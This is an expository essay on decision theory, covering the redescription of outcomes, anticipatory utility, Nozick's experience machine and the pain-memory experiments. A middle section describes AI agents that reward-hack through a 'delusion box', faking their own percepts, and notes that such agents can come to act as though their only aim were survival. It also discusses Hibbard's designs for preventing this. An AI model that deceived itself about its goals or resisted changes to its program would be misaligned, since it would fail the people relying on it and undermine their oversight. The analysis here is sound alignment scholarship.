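Savage derives an agent's utilities and probabilities from her preferences among acts, which requires a great many acts. As *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains, constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state, reveal how the agent ranks consequences, while acts with just two consequences reveal which events she thinks more likely. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* uses the name "rectangular field assumption" for the underlying requirement that every assignment of consequences to states count as an act. If "a mug, and she knows that the well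 works" is a consequence, some act must bring it about in every state, including those in which the well is broken. But nobody can know that a broken well works, so she would have to rank an act whose consequence is contradictory in those states.

Feelings are easier than knowledge to pair with every state. A pill could make her content whether or not the well worked, so "a mug and a feeling of contentment" can go with any state. But the problem returns if the feeling has to come from what she believes. Andrew Caplin, an economist who includes beliefs in the prizes that people choose between, gives an example in his lecture slides *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011). He considers a lottery in which a person thinks that A and B are equally likely while A in fact has a 90% chance. He calls it "not personally feasible", since she can't knowingly choose the 90% chance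 and go on believing in 50%. Somebody else might be able to put her in that position by hiding the real odds from her. Caplin accepts such lotteries as thought experiments in Savage's spirit.

That seems tolerable if we only want a tidy way to describe her preferences. It is harder to accept if the axioms are supposed to tell her how to choose, because she will never face these choices and odd answers to them would do her no harm. Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by having her rank propositions. She can evaluate "I get a mug if the well works and a towel otherwise", along with everything she would then know and feel, without breaking it into pieces and recombining them in impossible ways. But her preferences will then usually fit more than one set of probabilities.

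### Which differences between outcomes count

Redescription also threatens to prove too much. Take any scoring of acts, W, however bizarre. Describe each consequence of an act f as "what f yields in this state, after choosing f", and give it the utility W(f). The probabilities add up to 1, so

Σ p(s) · W(f) = W(f),

and the agent maximises expected utility after all. An agent whose preferences go round in a circle has no W, but it can escape in a similar way if each outcome also mentions the alternatives it turned down. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) uses a less crude version of the move on agents of a kind that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, who may give extra weight to the worst results of a gamble.

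The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1975 that, without constraints on how we interpret consequences, the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote him with approval and add that redescription protects an axiom only by leaving it with nothing to apply to, as happened with the woman's gifts. They also complain that people tend to stop redescribing as soon as they have the answer they want. For example, defenders of the axioms add regret to the one draw on which Allais's gamble pays nothing. But in his original version, someone who took a sure 100 million francs would presumably also feel regret if the gamble would have paid her 500 million, and once we add that, the result depends on how the regrets compare.

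Broome's requirements of indifference would limit how outcomes can be redescribed, because two outcomes would count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The woman passes this test, since it is not irrational to prefer a towel that settles her mind to one that doesn't. Someone who trades in a circle and says that a mug is a different thing after each trade would need to explain why it is reasonable to care about the difference.

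The philosopher James Dreier objected that a good reason can be available without being the agent's own. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest takes the middle slice of cake when there are three, but takes the smaller one when only the smaller two are on offer. Politeness would explain this, because she never takes the largest slice. If she was choosing on a whim, however, describing the outcomes in terms of politeness would make a polite guest's choices consistent, but not hers. One could instead separate outcomes only where the agent has a preference between them. Baccelli and Mongin like this best of the proposals they consider, but they doubt that we could always check whether she has such a preference. A person may truthfully say that she would have regretted the gamble, yet not distinguish the outcomes as the theorist does.

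Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all such limits. Suppose reason requires indifference between x and y, but someone pays to get x rather than y. Broome's rule gives x and y the same utility, which implies that she has wasted her money by her own standards. Schwarz thinks she has done exactly what she should, given what she wants, and that her desire is at fault. He grants that his approach makes any behaviour fit expected utility theory, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in that way. He doesn't consider this a defect, because he wants a general account of how goals and beliefs lead to action, whereas economists want one that predicts what people will buy.

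On Schwarz's view, an agent that values only experiences, like the occupant of the room, achieves little by satisfying the axioms at a single time, because an agent that values anything else can do so just as easily. Broome's rule is more demanding, but we can't use it to judge her coherence until we decide whether it is rational to prefer that a hidden device, like the one behind the wallpaper, not suffer. "Cold and suffering" and "cold and unfeeling" are different outcomes if that preference is rational, but the same outcome if only her own experiences can rationally matter.

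### Anticipatory feelings

Caplin and his fellow economist John Leahy treat experience in a more disciplined way. They apply expected utility to prizes that include psychological states, and they specify how those states arise. This limits what their theory can explain, at least once they choose a formula for those states.

Caplin's slides apply it to a disease that appears ten years from now. Let p be the probability that a patient gives to staying healthy. If she does stay healthy, her utility is αp + (1 − α). If she falls ill, it is βp, because she has at least lived in hope. Here α measures how much hope matters in the good case and β how much it matters in the bad one. Averaging over the two cases gives

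K(p) = p · [αp + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) · βp = (α − β)p² + (1 − α + β)p.

A free test that is equally likely to raise or lower p by δ leaves the average of p unchanged but raises the average of p² by δ², so it is worth (α − β)δ² to her. She takes it if α is greater than β and refuses it if α is smaller.

Suppose p is 0.5 and the test is perfect. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, staying ignorant is worth 0.6 and taking the test is worth 0.5, so she would pay to avoid the test. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, staying ignorant is worth 0.4, so she takes it. An ideal agent that cares only about how the world turns out has no reason to refuse free information, since it can always ignore what it learns. This patient can't ignore the result, because it changes how she feels for the next ten years.

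We can't tell from a patient's choices about tests which feelings she is trying to avoid. Those choices reveal only the difference α − β, so a patient with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5 would choose the same as one with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Caplin also notes that we could treat the curve K as basic and interpret it differently, for example as showing that people can tolerate average prospects but not the certainty of bad news.

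A second model concerns precautions. It follows the communication researcher Kim Witte's idea that frightening messages make people either protect themselves or stop thinking about the danger. In the model, a person's fear of a disease is the attention she pays to it multiplied by its probability and its harm. Taking a precaution lowers the probability but also reminds her of the disease. If a daily pill reduces her risk from 10% to 8% but makes her think about the disease 50% more, her fear rises by 20%, since 1.5 × 8 = 12, compared with 10 before. She may then refuse the pill even if it is well worth taking for her health, and a more alarming campaign would make her even less willing to take it. If the pill reduced her risk to 2%, her fear would fall and the same campaign would encourage her to take it.

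Caplin and Leahy's agents keep the usual axioms for lotteries over their enlarged prizes, and Caplin thinks the crucial one is as reasonable there as anywhere else. But their preferences can be inconsistent over time. For example, someone planning a holiday might get 6 units of pleasure from months of looking forward to it, but find the trip itself 3 units worse than staying at home. Beforehand she prefers going, by 6 − 3 = 3 units. On the morning of the flight she has already had the 6 units, so she would rather cancel. If she foresees that she will cancel, she can't look forward to the trip, and she loses the 6 units. She would do better to buy a ticket with a cancellation fee that would be worse for her than losing 3 units of pleasure, so that she would take the trip.

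Like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, she is committing herself in advance, but her preferences need not change as his did when he heard the sirens. On the morning of the flight, she can value those months of anticipation as much as ever. She cancels because the months are over and staying at home won't take them away.

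## Choosing between a true outcome and a pleasant illusion

The holidaymaker would do better still if a friend convinced her for months that he had booked the trip, then admitted on the last morning that he hadn't. She would get her 6 units of anticipation without losing 3 by going. She might have no complaint, since the anticipation was all she wanted. But a woman who wants a village well to work gains nothing from a forged letter saying that it does. An agent would serve her badly if it pursued her goal by looking for whatever would convince it that the well worked.

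A blogger who writes as JGWeissman described such an agent in 2010, in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*. Its programmers give it a function that calculates how good the world is, using whatever the agent knows at the time. They then tell it to choose the action after which it expects this function to return the highest number. Suppose it can either achieve a real result or arrange to believe in a better one that doesn't exist:

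| | What the world will be worth | What the agent will believe it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Real result | 6 | 6 |
| Illusion | 2 | 10 |

The agent expects to calculate 10 after arranging the illusion and 6 after achieving the real result, so it arranges the illusion. JGWeissman proposes that the agent instead apply the function now to the outcomes it predicts. It would then score the illusion at 2 and choose the real result.

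Let U(w) be the utility of a history w, and B(w) the utility that the agent will believe it has achieved in w. The two rules maximise

Σ p(w | a) · U(w) and Σ p(w | a) · B(w).

Actual and believed utility usually agree. If an agent updates a correct model and keeps track of its own actions, the utility it believes it has will, on average, equal the utility it has. This is why Kaelbling's robot can't gain by persuading itself that it has reached its goal. V, which scores observation histories in place of a world-based utility function, also gives the illusion only 2, because the history includes the act of arranging it. For B to reach 10, the agent must later lose track of what it did or stop drawing the right conclusion from it.

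### Predicting one's own false belief

A rational agent can predict that if it chooses the illusion, the world will be worth 2 and it will believe the world is worth 10. One reader objected that such an agent could never notice the illusion among its options, because it would have to infer both that the illusion leads to 2 and that it leads to 10. These inferences are consistent, since the first is about the world and the second is about the agent's future belief. Similarly, someone who sets her alarm clock ten minutes fast expects to wake up believing that it is ten past seven, though she knows tonight that it will be seven.

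The same reader replied that this might be true of people but not of computer programs, because a typical program stores its beliefs as a list of statements and treats everything on the list as true. If its goal is for some statement to be true, adding the statement to the list achieves the goal. This is a fair description of a simple program, but a program can also store "the well works" and "on Friday I will believe that the well works" as separate entries. A poker program has to separate the cards it holds from its opponent's beliefs about them in the same way.

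Another reader pointed to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It implies that a formal system able to reason about its own proofs can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. A system that accepted this principle for every P could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So an agent has reason to distinguish what it will believe from what is true even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

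### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study idealised agents, modelled on AIXI, that can write their own percepts. They place what they call a delusion box between the agent and its surroundings. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program, d, for the box to run. If the surroundings send the signal oₑ, the agent receives

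o = d(oₑ).

At first the box passes every signal on unchanged. The question is which agents will reprogram it once they are fairly sure it exists.

A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with its percepts, can set the box to deliver 1 forever. Let p be its probability that the box exists and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step. Not using it gives at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes that a world without a box would give it full reward. The agent will therefore use the box if p is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds when r is 0.5.

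A goal-seeking agent wants a certain sequence of percepts, and halves the value of its goal for every step it has to wait. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly, but three faked percepts would also satisfy the goal's definition. The honest route is worth 1/1,024 and faking is worth at least p/8, so the agent uses the box whenever p is above 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each percept it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to show itself something easy to predict.

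The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which wants percepts that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Ring and Orseau argue that it won't consistently use the delusion box, because it can't learn much from signals it has written itself. Its utility function still depends only on its history and its prior. So an agent can avoid illusions without a world-based utility function, as long as it wants something from its percepts that only the outside world can supply.

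The reinforcement-learning agent gets the reward of 1 it seeks from the box without being deceived, because it can leave the rest of its percepts untouched and go on learning about the world. Ring and Orseau contrast it with a human drug user, who loses some ability to reason. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are more like the drug user, because they must replace their real observations with ones that satisfy their goals. This blindness becomes dangerous if the environment can also rewrite the agents' code. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves as though its only aim were to survive, since it loses its stream of 1s only if something changes its program. A prediction-seeking agent also needs to watch for threats, but it makes prediction errors whenever it observes a complicated world.

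### A goal the agent has to infer

Hibbard designed an example in *Model-based Utility Functions* to show how an agent could have a delusion box and choose not to use it. We can picture his environment as three switches, s, r and v, each on or off. At each step, v takes r's previous setting and r takes s's previous setting. With probability 0.99, s turns on if exactly one of r and v was on, and turns off otherwise; with probability 0.01, it does the opposite. The agent can see s and v but not r. Its delusion box lets it replace its view of s and v with any settings it likes.

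The agent first learns how the environment works over a long training period. Apart from occasional slips, the visible switches go through a cycle of seven steps. Two switches have only four possible settings, too few to record a position in that cycle. When the agent covers its view for a while and then looks again, the cycle has usually continued correctly, so something the agent can't see must store the position. Three switches are enough, and Hibbard checked by computer that no other rules of the same short form produce the same pattern.

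The designer has to describe r before the agent has learnt its model, so Hibbard's function describes r as the environment variable that the agent does not observe. The function gives the agent 1 unit when its guess matches that variable, and 0 otherwise. Once the agent has learnt its model, r is the only variable that fits this description.

The agent's expected utility is then the probability that its guess is right. If it keeps watching, it always knows r, because r is whatever s was a moment ago. If it covers its view, it can be sure of r for one more step, 99% sure for the next two and about 98% sure for the one after that. Eventually its guess is no better than a coin toss. No picture it could put in front of itself would improve its guesses, because its model includes the fact that it has covered its view, so it leaves the controls alone.

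In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to predict a variable that it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that observes it can predict three steps in four with certainty and averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that deludes itself.

These agents avoid illusions because they need information to act on, not because they dislike being deceived. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learnt its rules would have no further reason to observe it. The occupant who heats the device behind the wallpaper could likewise wear goggles that showed her a beach without losing any information about the device, because she never got any from looking at the wallpaper. Hibbard watches films, which delude his observations, but he uses them to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real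 one.

An agent could also cheat by rewriting its utility function to assign every outcome the maximum utility. Hibbard proves that his agents won't do this if they discount the future at a constant rate, modify themselves only when doing so is a strict improvement, and live in an environment that can't read or alter their program. They judge any change by their current utility function, and by that function a future self that rated every outcome as perfect would do worse. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) similarly explains that he doesn't take methamphetamine because he predicts that he would stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

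The method depends on an accurate model, though Hibbard thinks that agents without one have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. An agent that learns what to value from people is a harder case, because it could raise its score by changing them. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that such an agent should judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at a different time.

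### The two pills

It is harder to say which kind of agent a person is. One reader of JGWeissman's post said happiness can be seen either as what we want or as a fallible detector of what we want. In the first case we should welcome any drug that produces enough happiness, while in the second most entertainment seems to trigger the detector when we haven't got what we want. JGWeissman replied that this depends on what else we value. Someone can value a good novel for itself and still not want a false belief that her children are well.

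A reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* devised a case in which you must choose between a true outcome and a pleasant illusion. Your best friend is dying, and there are two pills. If he takes pill A, he will recover, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet again. If you take pill B, he will die, but you will believe that he recovered and moved to another planet, and you will occasionally hallucinate pleasant conversations with him.

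The reader expects you to choose pill A, because you want your friend to be well and don't just want to believe that he is. This is a better test than the soldier on the grenade, because a hedonist could say that the soldier jumps to avoid years of guilt, but pill B leaves you no guilt to avoid. The only pain is what you feel between deciding and swallowing, and anyone who weighed only her own experiences would accept a minute of that for decades of contentment.

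One objection is that a hallucinated friend who is indistinguishable from the real one may be just as conscious. We can avoid this by replacing the conversations with a few forged letters. The objection is still instructive because it gives someone who cares about her friend a reason to ask what is behind the hallucination, while someone who cared only about her own experiences would have no need to ask.

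### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks the same question about a whole life. In his thought experiment, you float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While inside, you think it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out.

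Nozick thinks we would refuse, and suggests three reasons. We want to do things, such as write a novel, and not just feel as if we had done them. We want to be a certain kind of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. And we want contact with something deeper than what people have made. He then imagines a "transformation machine" that would give us any character we liked, and a "result machine" that would bring about in the world whatever we would have achieved, to show that no single addition would satisfy us. He suspects that we want to live our own lives, which no machine can do for us.

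In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, you plug in for life, and friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines. Nozick adds that we would not want our children to have lives full of satisfactions that rested on deceptions they would never detect. He also claims that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

There are two disputes about the experience machine. One is about what people value, and a single person who refuses the machine for Nozick's reasons shows that somebody values more than experience. Most of the literature concerns the other dispute, about what is good for a person, and treats the machine as an objection to prudential hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make someone's life better or worse for her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*,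 philosophers long regarded this objection as decisive, until others began asking people what they would choose and why.

### What people choose in surveys

Dan Weijers put Nozick's original question to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he reports that 84% preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those students gave reasons that ignored the terms of the question. A typical worry was that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, or said that coming out every two years would be depressing.

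The philosopher Felipe De Brigard turned the question round in a paper of 2010. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education describes, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door on a Saturday morning. He explains that your life so far has been a computer program, apologises for the mistake, and asks whether you would like him to unplug you. De Brigard gave different groups of about 24 students different accounts of the life outside:

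| Life outside the machine | Would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing like your life so far, with no other details | 59% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

The figure sometimes quoted from this study, that only 13% choose reality when they start inside the machine, comes from the prison version. The Monaco version is more revealing, because half the students turned down a life that was real and presumably more pleasant. Neither a love of reality nor a love of pleasure explains that choice. De Brigard attributes it to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. He still defends this explanation in the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds aversion to risk. The philosopher Basil Smith replied that the students would lose their friends and familiar surroundings by leaving, and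 that wanting to keep these is not irrational.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Most of his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of 77 students said that the machine would be best for him, whereas 16% would enter Nozick's machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) divides this difference of 40 percentage points among three changes to the story. Removing distractions accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and making neither option the status quo for 12. Status quo bias, narrowly defined, therefore explains less than a third of the difference.

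Rowland (2017) offers another explanation in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. People might think that reality and pleasure both matter, but that a large amount of pleasure matters more. This would also explain why more of De Brigard's students chose the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. To test the explanation, Rowland told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy whether or not his life was real. Seventy-three said that he should choose the real life. Participants couldn't answer that it made no difference, which is a serious flaw according to the Internet Encyclopedia. Rowland answers that they also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

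In later surveys, answers depended heavily on the wording. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% would enter an experience machine but 53% would take an "experience pill". The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so those who took it would stay in contact with the world and give up only feelings that fit it. When Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether a future would be good if every sentient being were connected to a machine for constant, heroin-like pleasure, only 5.3% said yes.

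*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) describes two newer surveys of Americans recruited online. The machine offered them a much more enjoyable life, with convincing and "enhanced" versions of the people they liked. In one survey, 42% of 140 people said they should accept. In the other, a different group of 101 people were also told that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. Weijers concludes that Nozick overrated reality and that people care mostly about each other.

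This conclusion doesn't favour the view that people value only experience. The machine offered both groups the same experiences of friendship. If some people would refuse it while their friends were outside but accept once their friends had entered, they may want to be with their actual friends, even though they couldn't tell from inside whether they were. Or they may have taken their friends' decisions as a recommendation.

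The surveys are a poor guide to how much people care about reality, since acceptance ranges from 16% to 68% depending on the story. Philosophers don't seem much more reliable. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr reports evidence that they aren't immune to these biases, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia, their answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than other people's. Most of the surveys also asked what would be best for the person who enters, and told participants to ignore everyone else. That excludes many things a person with a world-based utility function might care about, such as whether her work helps anyone. Even so, 32% refused in the version where their friends had gone and the machine offered far more pleasure.

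### Whether an undetected deception harms anyone

Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman thought experiment compares a true outcome with a pleasant illusion without the distraction of an experience machine. *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?* (Weijers, 2017) presents a version in which two men die believing that they had loving families, successful businesses and the respect of their communities. One was right. The other's wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had been stealing from the company. The two lives felt exactly the same, so a prudential hedonist must say that they were equally good for the men who lived them, but most people prefer the life of the man who was right.

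Weijers thinks we would prefer the honest life even if hedonism were probably true, because choosing it gives up no pleasure. Suppose you assign probability q to the view that unnoticed facts can make a life worse, and that on this view the deception would reduce well-being by d units. The honest life is then better by qd units in expectation, which is above zero unless you are certain that hedonism is correct. He calls this the freebie problem. A fair test would give the deceived man x extra units of pleasure, and you should then prefer the honest life only if qd is greater than x. With q at 5% and d at 20, one extra unit of pleasure would offset the expected harm of the deception.

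The story is also unlikely. Weijers doubts that a man could be surrounded by so much contempt without noticing that the hugs were less tender. And because we know about the deception, we can't easily ignore it when we judge how his life went for him. In Weijers's own story, Jenny and Fred are atheists who love discussing the case against religion. Fred secretly converts but keeps up the conversations because Jenny enjoys them, and his new faith makes him a more attentive husband. They die together in a balloon accident, and she never finds out. Weijers asks whether her life would have been better if Fred had stayed an atheist and made her less happy. Many readers will find this much harder to answer than the question about the businessman.

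Other hedonists accept the comparison between two lives that feel the same and explain why we prefer the real one. Roger Crisp asks us to compare a life of real scientific discoveries, courage and love with a machine life that feels identical. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that the real life also does some good for other people, so we may prefer it on moral grounds and mistake this for a judgement about what is good for the person who lives it.

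Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including our desire for contact with reality, so even a refusal to plug into the machine comes from pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this relies on psychological hedonism, which the refusals seem to contradict. His argument is also hard to use as evidence of what people value, because a desire that grew out of past pleasures can still be a desire for something other than pleasure, as Sober's criticism of Butler allowed. Silverstein's account might show that we would be no worse off in the machine, but it assumes that we now want to stay out of it.

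Weijers questions the claim that deception harms us because we don't want it. If we have no reason for not wanting it, he doubts that avoiding it does us much good, and if we do have a reason, that reason needs defending. The theory that we are better off whenever we get what we want is also awkward for critics of the machine, because it implies that people who want to plug in would be better off inside. Kagan (1992), in *The limits of well-being*, treats the issue as a question of whether to draw the boundary of well-being around pleasure, around mental states in general, or further out.

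Asking people directly doesn't settle whether an event you never experience can affect how well your life goes. Weijers has found that people answer confidently, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their back. But the choice between the pills doesn't depend on the answer, because you can believe that pill B would be better for you and still give your friend pill A.

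### Whether choosing the illusion is incoherent

JGWeissman's agent does something its programmers don't want, but it doesn't violate the axioms of expected utility. A complete history of the world includes what the agent will later believe, so B(w) is a utility function of w. An agent that maximises the expected value of B therefore satisfies all four axioms, as does one that maximises the expected value of U.

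Coherence over time is harder to achieve. Suppose a woman who cares only about her experiences enters a machine that will give her 10 units of happiness. Inside, someone offers her 1 more unit to look behind a curtain. She is sure there is nothing to see, so she expects to end up with 11. If the curtain hides the truth, and seeing it would leave her with only 3 in all, she has a reason before she enters to have the builders lock the curtain shut, because she foresees that she would otherwise choose to look.

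This conflict comes from a false belief, not from what she values. Her earlier and later selves both want the most happiness they can get, and they would agree about the curtain if they had the same information. A person with world-based values who chooses the true outcome and gives her friend pill A has the same problem. She will believe he is dead and may spend her savings on a memorial, so she might sensibly put the money out of reach beforehand. A perfectly sealed machine would cause less trouble over time than pill A.

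Nozick's first version of the experience machine allows a fairer test, because people come out every two years and know that their experiences were simulated. A woman who cares only about how her life feels can look back on two happy years and choose two more without regret. Another woman, who wanted above all to write a novel, will learn that she hasn't written one. If she still ranks writing it above seeming to write it, but chooses two more years in the machine seeming to write it, she is choosing the option she ranks lower.

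## Pains and deeds erased from memory

If the patient in the erasure case chooses the extreme pain, he won't know afterwards what happened to him, unlike people who leave Nozick's tank every two years. Suppose the moderate pain causes him 4 units of suffering while he feels it and 1 more through unpleasant memories, while the extreme pain causes him 10 units before the drug erases every trace of it.

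Lifetime-experience utility adds up everything he feels:

L = Σ v(eₜ),

where eₜ is his experience at time t and v(eₜ) is its value to him. Remembering pain is itself an experience, so the moderate pain scores −4 − 1 = −5 and the extreme pain −10. Final-memory utility depends only on m, what he remembers at the end:

F = f(m).

The moderate pain then scores −1 and the extreme pain 0, so F reverses the ranking that L gives.

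### What final-memory utility ignores

Final-memory utility may appeal to someone who doesn't want to depend on facts he can't check, because he only has to consult his memory. But if the end comes after death, it gives dying in agony the same value as dying asleep, because nobody remembers either death afterwards. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses the fact that people don't remember their own deaths to argue that forgetting a pain doesn't remove the reason to be concerned about it beforehand. If it did, someone who already knew he was about to die would have no reason to mind learning that his death would be painful.

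We could move the end to the last moment of consciousness, when the dying man still remembers the past hour. But then an hour of agony would count in full if he died at once, and not at all if a nurse gave him the drug and he lived for one more peaceful minute. F also treats false memories like true ones, so if a clinic could implant the memory of a wonderful holiday for less than the holiday would cost, he should go to the clinic.

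As long as he trusted the drug, an agent with this utility function would have no wish for the surgeon to stop, even while he was in pain. This would make him coherent over time, unlike a patient who chooses the extreme pain but then stops judging his situation by what he will remember and begs for it to end. But a human being probably could not feel extreme pain and be indifferent to whether it continued.

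### Pains that nobody can check

Lifetime-experience utility counts the painful death and the erased pain in full. However, its value can depend on facts about the agent's past that he can no longer discover. Suppose the patient wakes up with no memory of the last few hours. Either the surgeon used an anaesthetic, or the patient felt 10 units of pain and then took the drug. His body carries no mark and the hospital keeps no records. His full observation history would show which happened, but he no longer has it, so he can no more find out about the pain than about the device behind the wallpaper.

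Does this matter, given that he can't change the past? If his choices affect only the future, we can write

L = L(past) + L(future),

where the first term is the same whatever he does. It then drops out of every comparison, and he can ignore the question.

This relies on experiences simply adding up. Suppose instead that he thinks each further unit of pain is worse the more pain his life already contains, and measures the total badness by the square of the total pain. An operation that causes 1 more unit of pain adds 1² − 0² = 1 to the badness if he has never suffered, but 11² − 10² = 21 if he has suffered the erased 10. If avoiding the operation would add 5, he should have it in the first case and avoid it in the second. If he thinks there is a 0.1 chance that he suffered, the operation's expected added badness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3, so he should have it. If he puts the chance at 0.3,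 the figure is 7 and he should avoid it. He must rely on a probability that he can't check, like the occupant deciding whether to heat the device.

Future pains can raise the same problem without any squares. Imagine a cheap drug that paralyses patients and stops them from forming memories, while doctors disagree about whether it also stops the pain. Every former patient reports remembering nothing, as they would in either case. If the probability that the drug fails to stop the pain is q, and the operation would then hurt by 10 units, the patient should give up as much as 10q units for a reliable anaesthetic. He will never find out whether it was worth it. If the signals that reach him are the same whether or not he feels anything, his pain is a hidden state even in the strict sense. So a patient who values only his own experiences still has to consider some facts that leave no trace, because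 they are facts about those experiences.

### Why no function of memory can replace utility

A world-based agent makes the same choices as an agent that maximises a suitable function V(h) of its full observation history. Would maximising some function of only what the agent remembers also lead to those choices?

Let P(m | π) be the probability that policy π leaves the agent with memory m. An agent that scores memories by some function G gives the policy an expected score of

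Σ P(m | π) · G(m).

Suppose two policies, π₁ and π₂, lead to each possible memory with the same probability. Then every term in this sum is the same for both policies, so they get the same score whatever G is. If one of them has higher expected utility, no function of memory can rank them correctly.

The patient's original choice doesn't illustrate this, because he would remember the moderate pain. G could give −5 to that memory and −10 to a blank, which matches L. But suppose we add a reliable anaesthetic, which scores 0 on L and also leaves a blank:

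| Procedure | Lifetime-experience utility | Memory at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetic | 0 | Blank |
| Moderate pain | −5 | Moderate pain |
| Extreme pain, then the drug | −10 | Blank |

Any G must now give the anaesthetic and the extreme pain the same score. Scoring the blank by its average utility doesn't help, because the average depends on the policy he is trying to choose. The occupant's history had to include her actions for the same reason.

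The proof also applies to the occupant if she forgets whether she heated the device. The match with V holds only if any two histories that leave the same memory also have the same value of V. A written record of "10 units of pain" would be enough for the patient, even if he didn't remember the pain itself.

Erasure doesn't stop him from choosing well, because he chooses before he takes the drug and can still use V. But a patient who learned from memory alone could choose badly. After trying both the anaesthetic and the extreme pain, he would remember them as equally good and might choose whichever was cheaper.

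### Experienced and remembered utility

Ordinary memory can mislead people in a similar way. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, each student held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of them (69%) chose the longer one. In a replication, 24 of 37 people did.

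The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Yet the students tended to remember it as less uncomfortable overall, and even as less cold at its worst, though on average they knew it had lasted longer. Their recorded discomfort, on a scale from 0 to 14, was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials and fell by an average of 2.65 during the extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 were split almost evenly.

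Kahneman and his co-authors explain this by saying that people judge an episode mainly by its worst and final moments. In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings out of 10, supposedly given by someone every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a higher total, 19 compared with 15, but the average of its worst and final ratings is lower, 6 compared with 8. Similarly, patients' later judgements of a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel, did not depend significantly on its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

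In 1997, Kahneman and two co-authors used these findings to separate several meanings of "utility", which Read reviews in *Back to Kahneman* (2024). Instant utility is how good or bad a moment feels, and experienced utility is the sum of this over a period. Remembered utility is a person's later judgement of the period, and decision utility is what we infer from her choices. Lifetime-experience utility is therefore experienced utility summed over a whole life. Final-memory utility isn't quite the same as remembered utility, which Read describes as a yardstick with no feeling of its own. Recalling a pain can also hurt, and that hurt is part of experienced utility.

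Kahneman liked to tell a story about a man who had enjoyed a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech near the end. The man said it had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman thought it had ruined only his memory of the experience, since he had already had most of the pleasure. Read adds that the man will go on being disappointed whenever he thinks about it, and that this disappointment also counts as experience.

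Kahneman and his co-authors think the students in the cold-water experiment were not trying to get the best final memory. They doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. In their view, the students relied on memory to judge which trial had hurt less, and made a mistake. An agent with final-memory utility would not have been mistaken in making the same choice, because the extra pain gave it a better memory.

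Extra pain can also increase lifetime-experience utility if it improves later memories enough. Suppose a doctor ends a procedure with an extra minute of milder pain. This lowers the patient's utility by 1 unit but reduces the loss from his later memories from 3 units to 1, so he is 1 unit better off overall. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, considers whether doctors should do this and argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma.

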